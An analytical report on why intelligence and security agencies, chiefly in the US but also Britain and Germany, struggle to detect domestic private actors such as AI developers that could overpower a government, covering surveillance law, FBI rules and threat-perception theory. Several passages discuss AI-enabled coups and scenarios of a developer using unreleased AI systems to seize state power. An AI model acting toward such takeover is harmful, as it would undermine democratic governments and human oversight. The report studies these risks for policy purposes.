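# Why security agencies struggle to treat domestic private actors as strategic threats

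## What security agencies guard against, and what a private strategic threat would be

Security agencies are the parts of a government that protect the state itself: the intelligence services, the defence ministry, the armed forces and the national-security side of the police. Governments built them mainly to watch and deter other countries. For any important hostile state, the United States has analysts who study little else, a ranked list of what its spies should find out, war plans, and a line in the budget. A company at home may become just as powerful, but it deals mostly with regulators, such as competition lawyers, securities examiners and safety inspectors, who check whether it has broken a rule and are not responsible for assessing whether it could displace the government.

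Oligarchs and privately financed coups long ago raised the question of whether a private actor could be a strategic threat, and artificial intelligence has raised it again. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that powerful AI is being developed in the private sector with very little government oversight, whereas the state was closely involved in nuclear weapons and space exploration from the start. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), companies currently have the strongest motivation and ability to build such systems in the United States.

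In this report, a domestic private actor is a person or company of the country concerned that holds no state office and takes no direction from a foreign state. A strategic threat is an actor able to override, replace or disable a state's government, whether or not it intends harm.

### A foreign threat in four steps

To deal successfully with a threat, a state has to notice it, judge it to be a threat, have the authority to respond, and act. For a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan, for example, an office exists for each of these steps.

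What American intelligence agencies look for depends first on a list of priorities set by the president. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on the President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022) says these priorities should guide the agencies' budgets and staffing. Officials translate them into the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, considers perhaps the most important administrative tool in American intelligence (FAS's *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* describes a 2021 revision). *ICD 204* (2007), an early version of the governing directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes the framework's central matrix as ranking countries and non-state actors under each topic the president has approved. It tells the agencies to use the matrix when they assign collectors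 and analysts. The CIA then recruits informants, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign armies.

Analysts make the judgments, and the National Intelligence Council pulls their work together. In its Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) assessed China's capabilities separately from its intentions. It judged that the Chinese military is probably making "steady but uneven progress" on the forces it would need to seize Taiwan, but that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate with the heads of the CIA, the DIA, the FBI and the NSA.

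Hardly anyone doubts that the government has the authority to deal with a foreign army. The president commands the armed forces, and Congress funds them and holds the power to declare war, though the two argue over which of them decides.

The military command for the region, which went back to its old name, U.S. Pacific Command (2026), in June 2026, is responsible for acting. The Department of War's *Pacific Deterrence Initiative* (2026) requests $11.7 billion for the coming fiscal year, including $4.4 billion for exercises, training and experiments and $3.0 billion for infrastructure. I would not rely on the total, because the department leaves out anything it could easily move to another region, and *Defense Budget* (2025), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that earlier editions contained an inconsistent mix of programmes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the regional commander,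 Admiral Samuel Paparo, asked for $122 billion in all. The two figures measure different things, but both come from officials whose job includes asking for the money.

### The same steps for a company at home

The priorities matrix has room for non-state actors, so its form does not exclude private bodies. The 2026 threat assessment devotes pages to drug cartels, gangs and terrorist groups, but these are foreign or have foreign roots. Where the likely attacker is an American acting alone, the analysts attribute the threat to the foreign ideology that inspired him. American agencies are therefore used to private enemies but much less used to domestic ones, partly because the law restricts what they may collect on US persons, a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States.

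AI fits the pattern. The assessment's chapter on AI names China as the most capable competitor, treats the American lead as an advantage to keep, and mentions no American developer. At a July 2026 House intelligence committee hearing on the next generation of threats, former officials asked for more resources to protect American AI companies from Chinese espionage, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

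Much of what the government knows about the inside of an AI developer is what the developer chose to share. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that these voluntary arrangements will probably be insufficient as the companies come to have more to lose from openness, and that only a handful of companies have the technical expertise (CNAS (2025)).

It is harder to say who would judge whether a company is a strategic threat. Antitrust officials judge market power, and the FBI judges whether there is evidence of a crime. A company could satisfy both and still hold a dangerous lead over the state, without any official having neglected a duty. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses what would drive a government to decide that an AI developer is too important to leave in private hands. Analysts have decades of practice with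 the equivalent question about foreign armies.

Apart from rare use of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, the United States cannot compel private companies to work for it, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025). The government can, however, restrict companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two models made by the AI developer Anthropic, which responded by shutting off access for everyone, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Earlier that year the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from defence or federal systems on security grounds. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes this as the first use of that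 power against an American company.

Officials had used both tools mainly with foreigners in mind. According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, the export controls were reportedly imposed because users could get around the models' safeguards and Chinese or Russian military intelligence might exploit the models. The government acted quickly and forcefully against a domestic developer, but on neither occasion did it say it was worried that the company itself might overpower the state.

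If that ever were the worry, FBI agents with warrants and the courts would presumably act first, with soldiers as a last and legally awkward resort. A forceful early response to one developer could also make it harder for officials to notice warning signs at the next. Axios observed that after the June controls, American companies may be wary of showing their most capable models for fear of further intervention.

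### Three kinds of domestic private actor

The actors in question get their hold on a state in different ways.

One kind of private strategic threat is a company that a state depends on, which could disable part of the government's work by withdrawing its service. SpaceX is the familiar example. Its Starlink satellites carry Ukrainian military communications, and its rockets launch American astronauts and military satellites. Such a company may have no political aim, and its power comes from being good at something the state has stopped doing for itself or never did.

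Another kind of private strategic threat is the oligarch, who buys influence over the state and overrides the government while leaving it in office. In Russia in 1996, a handful of bankers helped pay for Boris Yeltsin's re-election and ended up owning large oil and metals companies whose shares the state had pledged to them as collateral for loans. An oligarch may also capture the agencies that should be watching him, meaning that they come to serve him instead of checking him.

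Some private actors plot to replace the government outright. In December 2022, German police arrested the businessman Heinrich XIII Prinz Reuss, whom prosecutors accused of planning to storm the parliament and install himself as head of a new regime.

Ordinary crime, even on an enormous scale, differs from a strategic threat because it leaves the government in charge. A company that fixes prices or defrauds investors breaks particular laws, and the government can prosecute it. Terrorists may want to bring a government down, but in a strong state they seldom have the means, and security agencies have clear mandates and long experience in pursuing them. An agent of a foreign state may look like a domestic businessman, but once investigators establish who directs him, the case falls to counter-intelligence, which has its own staff and legal powers. The remaining cases are harder because the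 actor is domestic, may be obeying the law, and is powerful enough to pose a strategic threat.

An AI developer might not stay in one category. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes one path on which a government comes to rely on a company's systems for critical operations, and political power gradually shifts to the company without anyone planning it. On another, an executive and a few trusted researchers deliberately use an unreleased system to seize power. The same firm could start on the first path and end on the second, and it is not obvious when an agency should become alarmed.

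### Decisive strategic advantage

The largest lead discussed in this debate is a decisive strategic advantage, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes as superiority sufficient for military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. An actor can be a strategic threat with far less power than that. A company that could paralyse its own government for a month would be a strategic threat to that country, even if it had no prospect of dominating any other.

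Some researchers think an AI developer could clear even the higher bar by automating AI research. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, whoever has the best systems improves fastest, so a small lead widens. Stix and colleagues give a rough calculation in which algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, but a developer's in-house system raises that to nine times. The developer then makes a year of ordinary progress in six months (9<sup>1/2</sup> = 3), and each improved system can speed up work on its successor. On this view, the developer would use its lead to produce new weapons, cyber attacks and industrial capacity that no rival could match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that, at the extreme, almost all global power could end up with a single country, company or person.

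The factor of nine is an assumption, and by itself it only doubles the pace. The argument holds only if the speed-up repeats many times and better software turns into physical power before anyone interferes. Amadori and colleagues report a rival school of experts who expect AI to replace much human work but not to produce military technology that would let one actor defeat all the others.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note labelled work in progress, takes the possibility seriously but ranks a private company as less likely to reach such a position than a government project or an international consortium. This is because the company's own government begins with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take control once the danger is clear. The argument therefore depends partly on security agencies, since it assumes that the government will notice the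 danger, judge it and act in time. Stix and colleagues doubt that the government would notice, because rapid progress that comes from software alone would not require new data centres or other hardware, which are the signs outsiders look for.

### Blind spot or safeguard

Democracies deliberately keep spies and soldiers out of domestic politics, so it would be unfair to call all this negligence. If an intelligence service may search a company's files to find out whether the company threatens the state, it can search a newspaper's or an opposition donor's files on the same grounds. The president sets intelligence priorities, so if these could include domestic companies, the president would decide which ones. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. An agency that watched AI developers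 on the president's behalf would therefore be working for someone who might also attempt a coup.

Each step in widening the definition of national security can also look harmless. FAS asked whether the definition should extend to pandemics, climate change, and even the readiness of many Americans to believe obvious falsehoods. It suggested only that the agencies publish more of what they know, but a government with other intentions could misuse an intelligence mandate over citizens' beliefs.

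However, this safeguard depends on whether a regulator, a legislature or a court can notice a company's growing power, judge it and restrain it. If one can, the limits on security agencies are a sensible division of labour. Otherwise there is a blind spot, whatever the reason for it. The answer may differ for noticing, judging and restraining, so each is worth considering separately.

An agency can miss a real threat, or it can raise a false alarm by treating something harmless as a threat. If it lowers its threshold for suspicion with the same information, it will have fewer misses and more false alarms. Better information could reduce both, but the limits that apply at home restrict agencies' ability to gather it.

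### What the evidence can establish

No single body of evidence settles how agencies behave towards powerful private actors at home. Statutes establish what agencies may do, which can differ from what they do. Theories of organisations and of civil–military relations give reasons to expect agencies to miss threats, but these theories need testing against events. Coup statistics give frequencies only for events that someone recognised and counted as coups. Case histories are the best way to find the step at which a response failed, though historians tend to choose dramatic cases. Official inquiries have had documents and sworn testimony that no outsider could get, usually because of an earlier scandal. The litigation over Anthropic's designation documents one decision by one government in unusual detail. Scenarios and exercises show how people reason about a private AI takeover but cannot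 establish how likely one is. Present oversight arrangements can be described fairly exactly, but few have faced a serious test.

Nearly all of this evidence has a selection problem, because threats that agencies quietly stopped and threats that nobody noticed leave little record. As an invented example, suppose a country has had ten known plots and its agencies failed to stop six, a failure rate of 60 per cent. The true rate could be much lower or higher with the same visible record. If the agencies had also quietly talked twenty other plotters out of their plans, it would be six in thirty, or 20 per cent. If instead twenty oligarchs had got their way unnoticed, it would be twenty-six in thirty, or 87 per cent.

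False alarms are no easier to count. Surveillance of a harmless company may stay classified for decades. If a government takes over a company before it has done anything wrong, nobody can later establish whether the danger was real, because nobody can observe what the company would have done otherwise.

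## What the law lets agencies look for at home

Under American law, what an agency may find out about a company depends mostly on who controls it and whether someone there may be committing a crime. A company's power alone, however great, does not justify surveillance. British and German law come closer to naming a domestic threat to the government as something an intelligence service should watch.

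### The foreign-domestic divide in American law

Congress limited the CIA's role at home when it created the agency in 1947. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Director of the Central Intelligence Agency*, gives the agency's head "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". The last phrase also bars the CIA from taking on the job of protecting the government against Americans, even by watching them. In 1975, after press reports of CIA spying at home, a presidential panel called the Rockefeller Commission examined these limits. Its *Legal Analysis* concluded that everything the CIA does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence.

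*Executive Order 12333*, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 and George W. Bush amended in 2008, applies a similar division to all the intelligence agencies. It defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations and persons, or about international terrorists. A company incorporated in the United States counts as a US person unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies other than the FBI may not gather foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of US persons, and only the FBI may search an American company's offices without its consent. The other agencies may still read what a company publishes. They may also lend experts to the police, so NSA computer scientists could help the FBI examine an AI model it had seized. A president can amend the order without Congress's approval.

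The rules on wiretaps come partly from a case in which three men were charged with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The attorney general had approved warrantless wiretaps that picked up one of the defendants, on the ground that the government had to protect itself against domestic groups trying to subvert it. Judge Damon Keith ordered the government to disclose the recordings, and the Supreme Court upheld his order without dissent in 1972. *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026), by the civil liberties group Defending Rights & Dissent, explains that the Keith decision established that the warrant requirement has no exception for domestic security, but left open whether one exists for foreign intelligence.

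Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the opinion, suggested that Congress might set different warrant standards for domestic security than for ordinary crime, because domestic security investigations tend to be long and aim at prevention. Congress never did. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created a special court and special warrants, but only for surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Agencies that want to wiretap a purely domestic enemy of the government must therefore meet the standards for ordinary crime.

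FISA's definitions, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, list seven kinds of foreign power. They include foreign governments, foreign-based political organisations, groups engaged in international terrorism, and any entity that a foreign government directs and controls. An American becomes an agent of a foreign power only by knowingly doing certain things for one, such as sabotage or clandestine intelligence gathering that may break criminal law, or by knowingly helping someone else to do them. An American company acting for itself will normally fit neither definition. The terrorism category could be an exception, because a terrorist group needs no foreign government behind it and its violence counts as international if the means used to carry it out cross national boundaries. A developer preparing lethal attacks from data centres overseas might therefore qualify, but one planning to take over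 the federal government from Virginia would not.

### What the FBI needs before it may look

The FBI works on both sides of the divide, as a police force and an intelligence agency. Its basic rules are the Attorney General's *Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations* of September 2008, which GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) still treated as governing in January 2026, together with an internal operations guide from 2024. The guidelines set out these levels of inquiry:

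| Level | What the FBI needs | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorised purpose, but no particular facts | Use public and government records, interviews, informants, surveillance that needs no court order, and grand jury subpoenas for phone or email subscriber details |
| Preliminary investigation | Information or an allegation that a federal crime or national security threat may exist | Use all lawful methods except electronic surveillance, searches that need a warrant, and some FISA collection; six months, with extensions |
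| Full investigation | Facts that reasonably indicate such a crime or threat | Use all lawful methods, with no preset time limit |
| Enterprise investigation | Facts that reasonably indicate that a group may be involved in racketeering, terrorism, another national security threat, or crimes of force with a political or social goal | Use all lawful methods, and study the group's members, finances and goals as a whole |

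Even in an assessment, the lowest level of inquiry, an agent with a proper purpose could interview an AI developer's suppliers and recruit one of its engineers as an informant without any facts that pointed to wrongdoing. GAO counted about 127,000 assessments that the FBI opened and closed between 2018 and 2024, or roughly 18,000 a year. About 14 per cent of those classed as Type I/II, which covers most checks on particular people and activities, became investigations. The FBI relies on its staff to report their own breaches of the rules and admits that this probably undercounts the breaches.

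Analysts have still more room, because the guidelines authorise the FBI to write overviews of present, emerging and potential threats, and these can cover domestic developments that affect national security. An FBI analyst could lawfully study whether any American AI developer might become able to overpower the government.

It is harder to formally classify such a developer as a national security threat, which would let agents investigate it without suspecting a crime. The guidelines' definition covers international terrorism, foreign computer intrusion, and spying, sabotage or assassination on behalf of foreigners. It also covers other "intelligence activities", meaning anything done for a foreign power to "affect political or governmental processes". An American company that secretly tried to control Congress for its own benefit would not meet the definition, though a foreign government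 that did the same would. The attorney general may add other matters to the list, but any addition must be consistent with Executive Order 12333, which describes most hostile activities as foreign.

The rules also bar agents from investigating US persons solely to monitor speech or the lawful exercise of other rights, and a company's lobbying would usually count as both. If the FBI learned in some other way how a company was trying to influence American politics, it would need the attorney general's approval before telling the White House.

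### Which crimes fit, and when soldiers may act

So the FBI will usually need to suspect a crime when the actor is domestic. Seditious conspiracy is the closest fit for a private seizure of power. It applies when two or more people agree to overthrow the government by force, or to use force to oppose its authority or hinder the execution of any federal law. The plotters need not have attacked anything yet, and the maximum sentence is twenty years. In 2022 a jury convicted Stewart Rhodes, who led the Oath Keepers militia, of seditious conspiracy over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, though President Trump later commuted his sentence.

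The statute is harder to apply to an AI takeover. Someone who used an AI system to lock officials out of government networks might never physically threaten anyone, so prosecutors would have to persuade a court that disabling computers counts as force. A conspiracy also requires at least two people, so an executive who had help only from AI systems would not be part of one, although one person can commit the separate crime of rebellion or insurrection.

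Some less dramatic offences might be more useful. Federal computer crime law punishes unauthorised damage to computers even if no one uses force. Courts have long held that people can conspire to defraud the United States by agreeing to obstruct the government's lawful work through deceit, so executives who agreed to mislead federal officials about what a model could do might commit that crime long before any attack.

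The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the federal armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The main exception, the Insurrection Act, lets a president send troops to suppress a conspiracy that obstructs federal law, or when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The president must first order those involved to disperse. Under an earlier version of the law, the Supreme Court held in 1827 that the president alone decides whether the need has arisen.

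On paper, a handful of people inside an AI developer could meet that test as easily as a mob, but the supporting intelligence rules suit mobs much better. When the FBI gathers information to help a president decide whether to send troops, the guidelines direct it to find out how many people are involved, how large an area they affect, how likely violence is, and whether state and local forces can cope. A takeover run from a data centre might involve five people in one building. The Act would also be useless against a developer allied with the president, who decides whether to use it.

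### A developer with nobody foreign behind it

Suppose an American AI developer, owned entirely by Americans, has secretly built systems that can disable federal networks and direct large numbers of armed drones. It has no foreign customers. Its chief executive has talked with two colleagues, always in person, about using the systems against the government.

The National Security Act would keep the CIA away from the company. The NSA could read its published research and could help the FBI if asked, but Executive Order 12333 would prevent it from collecting intelligence on what the company did at home. The FISA court could not approve a wiretap, because neither the company nor its executives would be a foreign power or an agent of one. Nor could the agencies target the company under Section 702 of FISA, which lets them obtain communications from American providers without individual warrants,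 because that section applies only to non-US persons abroad. (The authority lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year court certification from March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).)

That leaves the FBI, which could open an assessment to check for federal crimes without waiting for a tip. It could also approach the developer as a possible victim of Chinese espionage, which is a recognised ground for an investigation and might persuade the company to let agents in. The agents would then see only what the company chose to show them. Learning how capable the systems were would not by itself give them evidence of a crime, since no federal statute forbids a company to build or keep such systems.

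Suppose an engineer tells the FBI that the chief executive has talked about shutting Congress and the Pentagon out of their own networks. Her allegation is enough for a preliminary investigation, in which agents could issue subpoenas and work undercover. If she also hands over a written plan, the FBI probably has the facts for a full investigation of the executives and an enterprise investigation of the group around them. With probable cause, a judge could approve a search for the models and a wiretap, since Congress allows wiretaps for seditious conspiracy. The law would no longer be much of an obstacle, but the investigation would exist only because one employee decided to talk.

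If a private foreign investor with no government behind him bought control of the company, it would remain a US person and would not become a foreign power. But the investor himself is a legitimate subject of foreign intelligence, so the CIA could collect information about him abroad. If he fell within the subjects the FISA court had certified, the NSA could target his email under Section 702 and would pick up his messages to the executives in America. The FBI could then search the collected messages for the executives' names without a warrant, as it did for Americans 7,413 times in 2025 by its own count. The government's committee on foreign investment could also review the purchase, and the president could block or reverse it.

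The law would let agencies do much more if the investor were a front for a foreign government that directed and controlled the company, even though the systems and the damage they could do would be the same. The company would then be a foreign power under FISA, and the court could approve surveillance on probable cause to believe so, without evidence of a crime. The company would no longer be a US person under Executive Order 12333, but it would still be one under FISA, which withdraws that status only from certain kinds of foreign power, not including covertly controlled companies. The FBI would therefore still have to limit what it kept and shared about the company. But an attempt to influence American politics on the foreign government's behalf would now count as a national security threat under the FBI's guidelines.

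### Britain and Germany

Britain's Security Service, MI5, has a mandate that covers this danger more explicitly. The Security Service Act 1989 charges it with protecting national security, including against "actions intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy by political, industrial or violent means". This includes actions by domestic actors, even if they are neither violent nor criminal. In the example above, MI5 could investigate the executives once it had reason to think they meant to displace the government. To intercept their communications, it would need a warrant issued by a minister and reviewed by a judicial commissioner. The police would make any arrests.

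The British mandate still has gaps. It depends on intention, so it fits a plotter better than a company the state has come to rely on. MI5 must also safeguard the country's economic well-being, but only against people outside the British Islands. If a London company could halt the country's payments, MI5 would have to argue that this endangered national security more generally. MI5 may also make little use of parts of its mandate, as it did when it ran down its work against subversion after the Cold War, even though the words about parliamentary democracy stayed in the Act.

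Germany created its domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, to watch for enemies of the constitutional order. By law it gathers information on efforts against the free democratic basic order or the security of the state, and on attempts to interfere unlawfully with constitutional bodies such as parliament and the government. It needs factual indications of such an effort, a lower standard than the probable cause an American judge requires for a wiretap. It does not need to suspect violence. It has no police powers, because German law keeps domestic intelligence separate from the police.

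If the three executives were in Germany, they would probably fall within this mandate once there were signs of their plan. A developer that only wanted to make money might not, because the statute requires conduct with a political aim. The German approach also produces false alarms that American law makes less likely. The service spent years collecting material on Bodo Ramelow, a Left party politician who later became premier of Thuringia. In 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this had violated his rights as a member of parliament.

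### Law or willingness

American law already gives agencies enough authority to notice a private strategic threat at home, but officials choose not to use it. Agencies can do public research, conduct interviews, use informants and produce strategic analysis without a new statute, and a grand jury can demand documents without probable cause. If no American agency has studied which domestic companies could overpower the government, the legal divide between foreign and domestic intelligence does not explain why.

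Officials can also turn existing powers on a domestic target quickly when they want to. In September 2025 President Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence. That December Attorney General Pam Bondi told the FBI to list groups whose acts may constitute domestic terrorism and to set up cash rewards for information, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bondi orders FBI to launch ‘cash reward’ system*. Congress had not approved the memorandum. In an article that Techdirt republished in July 2026, Melinda Haas called it the legal engine behind a wave of terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters.

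Critics see this as an abuse of those powers. The Steady State's *Countering Domestic Terrorism*, from a group of former national security officials, describes the Bondi memo as a break with more than forty years in which investigations required a credible threat of violence or a criminal act. In Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026), Fields, a former FBI analyst, alleges that in early 2025 a senior Justice Department official told the FBI's Los Angeles office to investigate people for protesting at federal buildings. She heard of the order from a colleague. If her account is accurate, the rule against investigating people for their speech did not stop the official from giving the order.

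The 2025 directives at least invoked violence, which gave agents a crime to look for. There may be no crime when a company lawfully becomes indispensable or an oligarch buys influence through legal donations. No judge could then issue a criminal warrant, and the FBI could do little beyond an assessment and some analysis unless the attorney general stretched the definition of a national security threat. The law is the main obstacle to secret surveillance in such cases, and Congress could change that only within the limits of the Constitution. For an armed or criminal plot, the harder problem is getting the first piece of evidence.

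The government can also learn about lawful companies by requiring them to report. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Critics doubted that the Act authorized this, but no court decided the question, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

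## Why organisations built to face foreign rivals may miss domestic ones

American law gives officials considerable room to study a powerful company. If they do not use it, the reason probably lies in how they judge threats, what their employers reward and whom they depend on. Economists and political scientists have theories about all three, but most concern foreign armies, regulated industries or disloyal generals, so applying them to private usurpers takes some guesswork. Still, the theories lead to different predictions about what case histories should show.

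### Capability times intent

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer proposed a formula for how threatened one state feels by another: estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. Greenhough writes in *The origin of threat assessment* that a rule widely accepted when she worked as a defence analyst came from his paper. Singer's formula implies that a state will stop feeling threatened if either factor falls to zero. Singer, who was writing about disarmament, hoped to reduce capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough thinks the Cold War threat ended because the Soviet Union's hostile intent disappeared when it fell.

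Suppose an official scores capability from 0 to 100 and intent from 0 to 1. These scores are invented:

| Actor | Capability | Intent | Perceived threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Armed militia | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Leading AI developer | 90 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The developer is the most capable of the three, yet the official will worry about the militia five times as much. If the developer's true intent were 0.1, its score would be 9, twice the militia's. The same error of 0.09 in estimating the militia's intent would change its score by less than half a point. Mistakes about intent therefore matter most for the most capable actors, and the most capable domestic actors are often companies whose goodwill officials take for granted.

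Officials have to consider intent, because otherwise they would have to treat every large bank and electricity company as an enemy. But intent can change much faster than capability, for example when a company gets a new owner. A company that a state depends on can also do great damage unintentionally by going bankrupt, and Singer's formula would give it a threat score of zero until it failed.

People seem to discount threats from those they identify with. In *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception*, Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero (2007) ran three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States. Participants perceived more threat when their own side was militarily weak, and less when they shared an identity with the other side. The experiments dealt with military power, so they are only indirect evidence about companies. The effect may still apply, because a defence minister and an executive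 from the same country share much of their identity.

Personal acquaintance may make domestic actors even harder to treat as threats. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Keren Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare how leaders and intelligence agencies judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Leaders relied heavily on their impressions from private meetings, including the other leader's mood and tone of voice. Stansfield Turner, who ran American intelligence under Carter, said he had to allow that the president might understand Leonid Brezhnev better, because Carter had met him and Turner had not. A president meets the country's leading executives far more often than he meets a foreign enemy, and an analyst who distrusted an executive would find it even harder to say so.

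If Singer's formula explains why agencies missed domestic threats, officials will usually have known how powerful the actor was. Their files will contain little evidence for their belief that he meant well.

### The price of a false alarm

An official who suspects a company must also decide how sure to be before acting. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out the general rule for decisions in which one of the two possible errors is worse than the other. He wrote about computer programs that sort cases into categories, but the same arithmetic applies to a security agency.

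Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C<sub>f</sub> the cost of a false alarm and C<sub>m</sub> the cost of a miss. Assume for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing and that acting always stops a real threat. If the agency acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C<sub>f</sub>. If it waits, the expected cost is pC<sub>m</sub>. Acting is better when

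pC<sub>m</sub> > (1 − p)C<sub>f</sub>.

Adding pC<sub>f</sub> to both sides gives p(C<sub>f</sub> + C<sub>m</sub>) > C<sub>f</sub>, and so the agency should act when

p > C<sub>f</sub>/(C<sub>f</sub> + C<sub>m</sub>).

Suppose that wrongly seizing an AI developer would do society 10 units of harm, through lost research and frightened investors, and that missing a real takeover would do 90. Society would want the agency to act once the probability of a takeover passed 10/(10 + 90), or 10 per cent.

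The agency's own losses may differ from society's. If its officials act against the company and are wrong, they will face the lawsuits, the hostile hearings and the end of their careers, so suppose they feel the full 10 units. A takeover would hurt everyone in the country, and they might feel only a tenth of that loss, or 9 units. Their threshold for acting is then 10/(10 + 9), about 53 per cent. At a probability of 30 per cent they would wait, even though society's expected loss is 27 units from waiting and 7 from acting.

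By the same reasoning, an agency can be far too eager to act. After a terrorist attack, the press and Congress blame officials for missing the threat, while the harm from false alarms falls on people who may never learn that they were watched. If officials feel all 90 units of harm from a miss but only 1 unit from a false alarm, their threshold for acting drops to about 1 per cent. We would therefore expect agencies to act more readily against people who cannot retaliate than against companies that can, and to become more aggressive for a while after a notorious miss, even if the danger has not grown.

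Costs of this kind explain a refusal to seize a company better than a refusal to ask about it. Suppose a round of quiet interviews costs 0.1 units if the company is harmless and prevents, on average, a tenth of the loss, or 9 units, if it is dangerous. Society should then want the interviews once the probability of danger exceeds 0.1/(0.1 + 9), about 1 per cent. Even for officials who feel only a tenth of the loss from a missed threat, the threshold would be 10 per cent, well below the 53 per cent at which they would seize the company. An agency that never held interviews probably had some other reason.

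### What agencies are used to finding

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that much of what governments do results from organisations following standard procedures. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out missile sites much as they did at home and did little to hide them, which helped American analysts recognise them. The analysts' own routines worked well in that case because they had seen such sites before.

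Routines help less when a threat is new. Amy Zegart, who studies American intelligence, argued in *Spying Blind* (2007) that the CIA and the FBI failed to adapt to terrorism after the Cold War. She counted 340 recommendations for intelligence reform in major studies between 1991 and 2001, of which 268 led to no action. Agencies had built careers and budgets around the Soviet Union, and the FBI had also built them around solving crimes that had already happened. An analyst who spends years on an unfamiliar subject may find that no office wants the work and that colleagues who stayed with the old subject got the promotions.

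Agencies also tend to answer new questions with what they already know. In the cases that Yarhi-Milo studied, intelligence agencies inferred an enemy's intentions largely from its weapons, which they knew how to count. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. She also found that some American estimates of the Soviet Union were circular, because analysts assumed certain intentions when they forecast Soviet forces and then used the forecasts to infer Soviet intentions. A company that planned to disable a government's computers would have no tanks for agencies to count, and nobody has much experience of inferring political aims from a stock of computer chips.

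The way an organisation defines a threat can exclude a company before anyone looks at it. According to an essay in the CIA's public reading room, the agency had no doctrine of its own for describing an enemy and often borrowed from the armed forces, most obviously their idea of an enemy's "capabilities". The Pardee Center's *IP Equations* describes an academic forecasting model, International Futures, which defines threat as something that one country poses to another. Its designers based this definition on a database of military disputes between states, so a user would have to rewrite that part of the model to include a dangerous company.

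Routine is most convincing as an explanation of why agencies fail to notice threats. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that presidents choose the people who run the agencies and can overrule them on anything they care about, so blaming the bureaucracy lets elected leaders off too lightly. He has a point, but a president can only overrule an agency about a danger he knows about. The routine explanation implies that agencies will overlook a domestic actor until someone finds a foreign connection. An existing office will then take the case and may work on it very hard.

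### Agencies that need the company

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation usually serves the industry it covers. A company may gain or lose a lot of money from one decision, so it hires lobbyists, while most citizens do nothing because the cost to each of them is too small to justify the effort. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be stricter where trucks competed more with the railways.

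Later work focused on information. In a 1991 model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, agency officials learn things about a company that the legislature cannot see, and the company can reward them for keeping quiet. The reward may be a bribe or just the hope of a later job at the company. The model fits AI developers well because so few people in government can check what an agency says about an AI system.

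Unlike Stigler's regulators, a security agency may also be the company's customer. A defence ministry that launches its satellites on one company's rockets would lose the launches if it confronted that company. In the earlier example, this might raise the harm to the agency from a false alarm from 10 units to 30, and its threshold from 53 per cent to 30/(30 + 9), or 77 per cent. Even entirely honest officials could then defend the supplier in every argument within the government.

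Dependence of this kind can turn into capture, but a historian can sometimes tell the two apart. An agency that merely depends on a supplier should look for a second one and become tougher on the first once it has an alternative, whereas a captured agency will keep protecting the company and may even obstruct its competitors. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warned in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars allege capture too readily. A good argument may have persuaded an agency to side with a company, so proving capture requires some sign that the company's influence moved the decision away from the public interest.

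### Guards strong enough to take over

Even an agency that sees the danger and needs nothing from the company may be too weak to act, because its government wanted it weak. A force strong enough to stop a private usurper might also be strong enough to overthrow the government, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma.

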